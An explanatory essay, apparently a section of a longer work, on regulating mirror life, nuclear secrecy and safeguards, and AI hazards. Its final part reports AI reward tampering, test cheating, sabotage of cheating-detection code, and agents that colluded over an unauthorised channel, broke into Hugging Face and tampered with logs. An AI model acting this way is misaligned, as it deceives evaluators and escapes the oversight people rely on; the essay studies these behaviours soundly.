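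They also rejected the kind of safeguard that Curtiss had designed. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium that depended on an artificial nutrient, but it might escape through mutation or human error. Even if it never did, its existence would make it much easier for someone else to make a version without safeguards. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean with them.

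In an article published by Think Global Health, two members of the group estimated the time available at 10 to 30 years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) uses the same range. These forecasts depend as much on funding and research as on biology. The Straits Times article mentions a 2026 experiment in which researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a cell-like system that could grow and divide for a few generations. The system was not alive and had ordinary handedness, but it suggests that biologists are getting better at building cells. The article also cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks that powerful AI could shorten that time considerably.

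### Which parts are evidence

Adamala and colleagues called their analysis "necessarily uncertain". Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. But some of the report's claims are much better supported than others.

| Claim about a mirror bacterium | Basis |
|---|---|
| It could live if it had suitable food | Follows from the symmetry of chemistry |
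| Its proteins would provoke weak antibody responses | Experiments on individual mirror proteins |
| Ordinary bacterial viruses could not infect it | Strong inference from how those viruses reproduce |
| It could multiply inside many animals and plants | Inference from studies of immunity and nutrients |
| It could spread worldwide and cause mass deaths | Inference that depends on several uncertain steps |

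The first claim is as well established as the rocket equation. If every molecule in a cell and its food were reversed, the chemistry would work the same way. It is harder for biologists to predict how a mirror cell would fare against ordinary life, because the two have never interacted.

In the worst case, a mirror bacterium would have to find food, get into bodies, evade their defences, multiply enough to kill and spread widely. If each of these five steps had an independent 50% chance of being possible, the chance that all five are possible would be about 3%. These numbers are invented, and the steps are not independent, since reversed handedness would help the bacterium at several of them. But even a much smaller chance of a disaster this large would be alarming.

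Researchers cannot settle the question as Rowe and Martin did, because testing the most important claims would require making a living mirror bacterium, which is what they are trying to avoid. They can still test parts of the argument safely. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. If immune cells handled such molecules well, the case for a ban would be much weaker.

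### The case against alarm

Reversed handedness might hurt a mirror bacterium as well as protect it. Many germs attach to cells or break into them with molecules that fit the host's own, and a mirror germ's molecules would no longer fit. It also could not use much of the food around it, and defences such as stomach acid would work on it as well as they do on other bacteria. Adamala and colleagues answer that some nutrients have no handedness, and that a germ facing almost no resistance might not need special tools. Their answer is plausible, but it depends on how much of the immune system would fail.

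Some experts also think the organism may be much further away than the warning suggests. At a National Academies workshop, individual speakers said natural barriers might limit progress towards a self-copying mirror organism, and that it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. Others wanted research to narrow the disagreement among experts. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that fear of a distant organism should not stop this work.

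Mirror molecules are already useful, because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system mostly ignores them. According to The Straits Times, more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. One of them, etelcalcetide, is made almost entirely of these amino acids and treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients.

Adamala and colleagues want this research to continue, and they argue that chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. But the UK Government says in a science advice note that chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror molecules in large quantities, and that the wish to do so is a key reason for developing mirror organisms. A ban would therefore prevent large-scale production of these molecules unless chemists found another method. The government also warns that badly designed restrictions could harm work on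 medicines.

Another objection concerns who is raising the alarm. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, observes that public funders in the United States, China and Europe paid for early mirror biology. Philanthropies and networks concerned with existential risk have supported much of the campaign against mirror life. Their support is a good reason to look for reviewers with other backgrounds, but it does not make the immunology wrong. Several people who signed the warning were also giving up a goal of their own.

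The sceptics make a strong case against treating the worst outcome as certain and against restricting work on mirror molecules. Their case for building a mirror organism is much weaker, because few people claim it would do anything chemists could not eventually do another way. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, as saying that "pretty much everyone" agrees that creating mirror life is a very bad idea.

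### Where to draw the line

Few people defend making a mirror bacterium, so most of the argument is about how early in the research to stop. Experts at a UK government roundtable in January 2025, summarised in the government's *Mirror life*, wanted regulators to distinguish clearly between individual mirror molecules and anything that could reproduce.

The boundary between them is not clear-cut. Some scientists want to prohibit making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, according to the World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Adamala and colleagues would forbid making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins and consider monitoring sales of some ingredients. The British advice note suggests a limit on the length of mirror DNA, which would still allow the short pieces useful in medicine.

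Drawing the line early gives more protection but prevents more useful research. The Straits Times article, whose writers helped host a conference on mirror life in Singapore in September 2026, recommends scrutiny that increases as researchers combine more of the necessary abilities. A report by the research organisation RAND gives a more pessimistic view of gradual control. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the report warns that there would be few reliable early signs, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded.

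Collingridge's advice to choose technologies whose mistakes people can easily correct therefore supports a ban on mirror bacteria. Regulators can lift the ban if they later learn that the bacteria would be harmless, as the NIH did with its rules for K-12, but they may be unable to undo the harm if they permit the bacteria and turn out to be wrong.

### Funders, committees and the missing treaty

Funders were among the first to act. Several philanthropic organisations said they would not fund research aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to the encyclopedia article *Mirror-image life*. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

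In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* described the risks from mirror molecules as low and those from self-copying mirror life as "extraordinarily high". The board, which advises the Secretary-General, proposed a global forum to agree on limits. The newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* reports that an American non-governmental group and a Chinese arms-control association issued a joint statement that nobody should ever create such organisms. The statement could be a useful start, since both countries have funded mirror biology, but neither group can bind its government. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting more detailed recommendations.

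The United States has gone furthest. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to add these conditions to their grants and contracts. The prohibition does not normally cover work done purely on computers, much as Freitas exempted simulations from his proposed ban on replicators.

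Like the 1976 guidelines, the policy is enforced through federal funding. It only encourages institutions without such funding to adopt similar controls, though ignoring it could make them ineligible for federal funding later. According to its first footnote, stopping all dangerous research of this type, including privately funded work, would require a new law. In the 1970s Congress considered several bills to extend the recombinant DNA rules to private companies, but none passed.

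No treaty deals specifically with mirror life. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons however people make them, so it forbids member governments to develop mirror bacteria as weapons. But it allows work for peaceful purposes and has no inspectors. A privately funded laboratory that built a mirror bacterium out of scientific curiosity would not break any worldwide rule.

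## Secrecy, inspection and treaties: nuclear weapons

Unlike the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 but kept publishing, the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues in 1939 to keep experimenting but stop publishing. He feared that Germany would use their results to build an atomic bomb. After the war, governments instead tried to control the materials needed to build one.

### Szilard's campaign

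Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in the early 1930s. If a neutron hit a nucleus and released two more neutrons, each could do the same, and the energy would multiply. The historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind.

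In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. He suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a bomb, which he considered unlikely, while Szilard wanted to assume that a bomb would work and take precautions.

By mid-March, Fermi and Szilard's colleagues at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had both found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Joliot published first, but nobody had published how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia papers, and Szilard's friends cabled Paris to ask Joliot's team to do the same. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered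 what, but the journals would not print them. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, as did the editor of the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all important American physics papers.

Joliot refused. He blamed a press report that another American group had already announced similar results, although that group had found a different and harmless kind of neutron. According to Weart, Joliot's team also disliked secrecy, expected nuclear power long before nuclear bombs, and needed credit for discoveries to raise money. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees had proposed.

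On 22 April 1939 their laboratory defeated the plan on its own by publishing an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Once war broke out, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. When Szilard asked a government committee to act, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself sustain fission. That element, plutonium, was used in the Nagasaki bomb.

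In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of Turner's process because they had not noticed its connection with fission. Other scientists protested, and the protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks, a committee of physicists was censoring the whole field without government involvement. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to publish research that journals had withheld.

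### The graphite secret

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is much easier to get than the main alternative, heavy water. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to.

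In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured much higher neutron absorption in graphite than Fermi had. The German project gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which it never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and concluded instead that Bothe's graphite really was unsuitable, because it contained about 7 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. They recalculated the graphite's absorption as 7.7 millibarns (thousandths of a barn), compared with Bothe's figure of 9.2. The best graphite in the first American reactor measured 4.1, and the value for pure carbon is about 3.2.

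Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. The German army knew about it by February 1942 but thought producing purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, in January 1940, and it badly needed its own coke for steel. The Americans also struggled until the winter of 1941–42, when they found an unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company.

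Fermi's secret value for carbon was 3.0 millibarns, the same number that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, had predicted in 1939. Publishing it might have led the Germans to look for impurities a little sooner, but it would not have given them clean coke. Park and colleagues make a strong case that the German graphite was impure, since a simulation with Hanle's boron figure matches Bothe's corrected measurement to within 1%. It is harder to know how the German army would have responded to an encouraging American paper in 1940. Still, secrecy about graphite probably mattered much less than Weart believed.

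### Dangerous and safe activities

Secrecy could only delay other countries in building nuclear weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that in September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that others could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to study international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, led the group. Oppenheimer was its nuclear physicist, and the other three came from industry. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) first considered the most obvious idea, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors. The consultants unanimously concluded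 that this would not work while countries ran their own nuclear industries.

Their main reason was rivalry between countries. Making fuel for power stations and making explosives for bombs involve many of the same steps, so a country with its own nuclear industry could easily turn it to weapons. Its rivals would suspect it of cheating, which would tempt them to cheat too. Inspection would also be hard, because inspectors would have to watch every step. A single plant for enriching uranium (increasing its share of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions most easily) might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such dreary police work, but without them the inspectors might not recognise a new type of factory.

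The consultants then looked for a physical limit that would make the job easier. Uranium is the only reasonably abundant natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also become bomb material, but only with the help of uranium. They did not expect any discovery to change this, and none has. They were wrong about fusion, which they thought nobody could achieve on Earth in the foreseeable future. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but such a bomb needs a fission bomb to ignite it, so controlling uranium would still have worked.

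In the chapter on "safe" and "dangerous" activities, an activity is dangerous if it helps solve one of three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making the bomb. An international authority would own every uranium mine, enrichment plant and plutonium-producing reactor. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and operate some kinds of power station.

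Under this plan, an inspector who found a country mining its own uranium would not need to work out what the uranium was for, because mining itself would break the rules. The authority would also spread its plants among different countries. If the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would start far ahead.

### Why fuel could not be made safe

The consultants wanted power stations to count as safe, so they relied partly on "denaturing" the fuel, which meant mixing in another isotope of the same element to spoil the fuel for bombs but not for reactors. Isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so chemists could not remove the added isotope, and a country would need an industrial plant to separate it.

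The report itself warned that better bomb designs might change this. After some public confusion, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Bethe, issued a statement, which appears with the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They estimated that a country would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or perhaps only months if it already had a secret plant. They also admitted that some denatured materials could still explode, though much less powerfully.

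Zaidi and Dafoe's claim that denaturing is not technically possible is right about plutonium but too sweeping about uranium. According to *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants today, classifies uranium that is less than 20% uranium-235 as needing further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon. But the agency treats all plutonium as directly usable in weapons unless at least 80% of it is plutonium-238, a rare isotope that gives off a great deal of heat.

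The usual way to denature uranium-235 is to dilute it with uranium-238, which turns into plutonium inside a reactor. A country can therefore extract bomb material from the spent fuel of an ordinary nuclear power station, even though the fresh fuel is useless for a bomb.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals, and he changed them considerably. He left much of the mining to private companies and demanded swift punishment for violators, with no country able to veto it. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium resources as a first step.

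The Soviet Union replied in June 1946 with its own plan, under which countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months and each government would punish its own violators. It also insisted on keeping the veto. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Abolishing the veto was a poor reason for Baruch to risk losing an agreement. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not it had a veto. The order of the steps mattered more, because under Baruch's plan the United States could have learned what uranium the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the plan while keeping its own bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would have had to disarm before they could be confident that nobody else was building a bomb.

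A better negotiator would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because their army in Europe was shrinking. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The combined nuclear arsenals grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

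### Counting plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, left enrichment plants and reactors in national hands and relied on inspectors, an arrangement the 1946 consultants had advised against. Five countries that had already tested bombs could keep them, though they promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire bombs, and in return they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

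Countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Operators measure what enters and leaves each plant, and inspectors check the records, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering. For each period, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors must decide whether a discrepancy is an error or a theft. The IAEA's threshold is 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb, allowing for waste.

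This is easy to check at a power station, where inspectors can count whole fuel rods. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. A large plant might handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium:

800,000 kg × 0.01 = 8,000 kg

If the measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth.

The smallest theft that inspectors can reliably detect is larger still. Suppose the yearly result has a standard deviation of 80 kg. If inspectors want a 95% chance of catching a theft and a false alarm only 5% of the time, the theft must be about 3.3 times the standard deviation, or 264 kg, which is enough for 33 bombs. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, they would have to measure a year's plutonium to within about 0.03%.

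Checking every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. About 667 kg passes through in a month, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg, and inspectors could detect a theft of about 22 kg. But someone could steal less than that each month without being detected. Random monthly errors partly cancel out and come to about 23 kg over a year, but if one badly calibrated instrument causes them all, they add up to 80 kg again, another example of a common-cause failure.

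In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* attributes this to technical and political obstacles. Cameras, seals and radiation detectors at the exits partly make up for this weakness, because a thief would have to get past them as well as hide the loss in the accounts.

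The best-known cheats hid their activities or made false declarations, rather than relying on measurement errors at a large declared plant. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places, but countries can decline to sign it. In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Despite this evidence, other governments could not make North Korea stop. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

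### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no such inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the weapons programme until 1992.

Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, attributes the lack of monitoring in the Biological Weapons Convention partly to powerful countries not finding biological weapons very useful. Governments considered chemical weapons more effective on the battlefield, and the treaty banning them has inspectors. Trager argues that even a treaty that some countries violate can do good, because scientists cannot openly work on the weapons and few governments admit to having them. He concedes that nobody can be sure what would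 have happened without the convention. The lack of admissions is weak evidence that the convention works, since the Soviet Union had a programme and did not admit to it.

Inspectors would also have a harder job with germs than with plutonium.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Essential material | Uranium or plutonium, which does not multiply | Germs, which can grow from a tiny sample |
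| Equipment | Mostly specialised | Often the same as for vaccines or medicines |
| Traces | Radioactive particles that can reveal how someone made them | Germs that may also occur in nature |
| Difference from peaceful work | Partly measurable, such as the level of enrichment | Mostly a matter of purpose |

Biological weapons have no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold. With enough food, one gram of bacteria would become a tonne after 20 doublings, which can take less than a day. A country could destroy its entire stock before an inspection and regrow it afterwards.

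Limits on a technology are therefore easiest to verify if it needs a scarce material that people can measure but not grow, and equipment that is hard to hide and has few other uses. Verification is also more useful if turning a peaceful programme into a weapon takes long enough for others to respond. Drexler thought a global ban on replicators would fail because they have almost none of these features. Even limits on nuclear technology have become harder to verify. The first enrichment plants were enormous, but modern centrifuges use much less space and electricity, and Iran put some centrifuges inside a mountain.

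### The record up to 2026

Five countries tested nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1964. Since then, India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested them, and Israel is widely believed to have them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. That leaves nine nuclear-armed countries in 2026, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared there might be by the 1970s.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. Many countries never wanted a bomb, could not afford one, or relied on an ally's. Trager notes that American-style security guarantees have made it easier for countries to do without nuclear weapons. He also cites critics who think that sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use has led some countries to build bombs they would not otherwise have built. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test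 in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Policy has done less to restrain countries that already have the bomb. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026.

Inspectors can estimate how much enriched uranium a country has, but they can easily lose that ability, as they did in Iran. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contained roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's threshold of 25 kg per bomb. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA. Inspectors could then no longer verify where the uranium was.

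## Artificial intelligence: hazards predicted from theory and what tests found

Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium or plutonium because every bomb needs one of them. An AI system is harder to judge by its parts, since a dangerous one may run on the same chips as a harmless one and differ only in how it behaves. In the early 2010s, when very capable AI still seemed far off, a few researchers tried to work out mathematically how whole classes of AI systems would behave.

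### From spacecraft to software agents

*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, by Luke Muehlhauser and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, proposed starting from the mathematical definition of a type of agent (a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them) and deriving what any agent of that type would do. Engineers at the time made AI safer mainly by testing programs or proving that their code met a specification, and both methods need a program that already exists.

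The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cited a precedent from computer security. In 1973 Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to let an untrusted program work on confidential data without leaking the data. Blocking the program's ordinary outputs is not enough, because the program could also signal through side effects, such as how heavily it uses the computer. According to MIRI, researchers successfully studied these covert channels decades before anyone saw one in the wild. Lampson had an advantage, though, because he was analysing kinds of computer that already existed.

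Muehlhauser and Hibbard had only a mathematical model to work with, called AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined. AIXI starts with every world that a computer program could simulate. It gives more initial weight to worlds with shorter programs, so a world whose program is 10 bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI discards the worlds that conflict with what it observes, then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward across the rest.

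No computer could run AIXI, because the calculation never ends. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore excluded the original version from exploratory engineering and relied on variants that a computer could, in principle, finish calculating. A rough approximation of AIXI has learned to play Pac-Man.

This departs from Drexler's method in an important way, because his designs were deliberately worse than the best possible machine, whereas AIXI reasons better than any real machine could. A proof about a perfect reasoner suggests where more capable systems might be heading, but it has no design margin for the ways real systems differ from the ideal.

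### Agents that seize their own reward

In the 1950s, researchers connected wires to the reward centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. The rats kept pressing it, even when they could have been eating. AI researchers call the equivalent behaviour in a machine "wireheading". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward, according to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*.

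Ring and Orseau gave a more formal argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its own observations. A reinforcement-learning agent's reward is part of what it observes, so the agent could use the box to set its reward permanently to 1, the highest value.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability *P* that such a box exists, and it expects an average reward of *r* if the box exists but it works honestly instead. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Working honestly is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time:

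P > 1 / (2 − r)

The threshold is about 83% if honest work earns 0.8, and 67% if it earns 0.5. Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had explored enough to become as confident as necessary.

They considered three other kinds of agent. The first pursued a goal that it recognised from its observations, and it would also use the box, to fake the goal. The second tried to predict its next observation, and it would use the box to make its observations predictable. Only the third, which sought knowledge, would not use the box constantly, because it would learn nothing from observations it had invented.

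Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's own program. In a simplified case, they found that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box had the same best strategy as an agent whose only purpose was to survive. Once the agent controlled its reward, the main remaining threat was that something might alter its code. They called most of their reasoning "arguments" rather than proofs.

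In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) assumed that a reinforcement-learning agent aims to maximise its expected reward, which is different from anything its designers want. If people supply the reward, such an agent would have a reason to replace them with a machine that does so more reliably. Hutter had raised a similar possibility in 2005, when he discussed an agent that manipulated or threatened people for reward.

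Dewey suggested building agents that learn what to value. Such an agent would start with many possible sets of preferences and use evidence to work out which are most likely to be right. This moves the difficulty to the designers, who have to specify what counts as evidence.

### When tampering pays

A simple example shows how the incentive depends on how far ahead an agent plans. A cleaning robot earns 0.8 points per step for honest work. It could instead spend three steps tampering with its reward, earning nothing during that time, and then collect 1 point per step without cleaning. Over *n* steps, honest work earns 0.8*n* and tampering earns *n* − 3. Tampering is better when:

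n − 3 > 0.8n, or n > 15

| Steps the robot plans ahead | Reward from honest work | Reward from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 15 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 16 | 17 |
| 100 | 80 | 97 |

A robot that behaves well when it plans 10 steps ahead could therefore start tampering when its designers let it plan 20 steps ahead, even with the same reward.

Supervision helps, but over a longer horizon it must catch tampering more reliably. Suppose a robot loses all its reward if a supervisor catches it tampering. Over 20 steps, a 6% chance of being caught is enough to make honest work the better choice. Over 100 steps, the chance must be about 18%, and for very long horizons it approaches 20%.

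*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed changing what the agent values. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then judges each plan by what the model predicts will happen in the world, instead of by the reward it expects to observe.

With this change, the cleaning robot values a clean floor. Over 100 steps, cleaning without tampering is still worth 80, but tampering and then doing nothing is worth 0, because the robot's model predicts a dirty floor. If the robot went back to cleaning after tampering, it would still have wasted three steps. The robot therefore no longer gains anything by tampering, however many steps ahead it plans.

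Hibbard demonstrated the idea with two small simulated worlds. In one, the agent must guess the value of a variable that stays the same for four steps and then takes a new random value. If the agent keeps watching, it can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it fakes its observations, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. The result depends on the world being partly random, since an agent that could predict everything would not need to keep watching.

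Hibbard acknowledged that two examples are not a general proof. The designers also have to describe what they want before they know what the agent's model will look like. If "clean floor" in the robot's model means "the camera shows a clean floor", tampering is worth *n* − 3 again. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), he answered that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading. His example was a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

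Dewey's problem remains even with an accurate model, because an agent that values human approval can gain it by changing the humans. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) proposed giving no value to actions that make people easier to please. He found it hard to imagine a proof that this would work, and thought designers might have to settle for a probability that it would.

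### Experiments with real systems

By 2017 researchers could test some of these ideas on learning programs. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues, including Orseau, built small games with two scores, a reward that the agent received and a measure of good behaviour that it could not see. In one game, the agent was supposed to water tomatoes but could step on a square, essentially a delusion box, that made them all look watered. Two standard learning programs found this square and earned high rewards while neglecting the tomatoes.

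Language models first learn to predict text and only later receive training with rewards, which raised a new question about whether they would tamper with those rewards. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained an Anthropic model on tasks where it could earn reward dishonestly, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A similar model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials, so practice with small cheats had led to the reward tampering.

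Most later experiments studied reward hacking, which usually means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored without taking over the reward itself. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that when models were told to beat a strong chess program, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the testing organisation METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks and 30% on another, where it could usually see the code that scored it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that a review of GPT-5's reasoning also detected many cases of cheating.

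All such figures require a difficult decision about what counts as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by altering the tests for programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks this way. On a different set, stricter instructions cut its cheating rate from more than 85% to about 1%.

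In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on programming tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in other situations. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated but was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere.

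These experiments were designed to allow cheating, and some made honest success impossible. They are good evidence that models can behave this way, but poor evidence of how often they do so in ordinary use.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. R&D World gives the results under three scoring rules.

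| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in each case. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating also meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks. There were few of these to begin with, as only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR considered none of the three figures robust, but believed Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

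The record cheating rate may partly reflect better detection, since METR could read Sol's raw reasoning. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. The result still matters because governments and companies use such measurements to decide what precautions a model needs. Testers may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly if they count cheating as failure, or credit it with abilities it doesn't have if they count cheating as success.

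### The motive in the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

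METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, came to a different conclusion. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole benchmark. They then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

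If METR is right about the motive, the agents were trying to influence the mechanism that judged them, which is closer to Ring and Orseau's prediction than stealing answers would be. The message board was also a failure of confinement, the problem Lampson described 53 years earlier, although he was concerned with programs leaking data to people.

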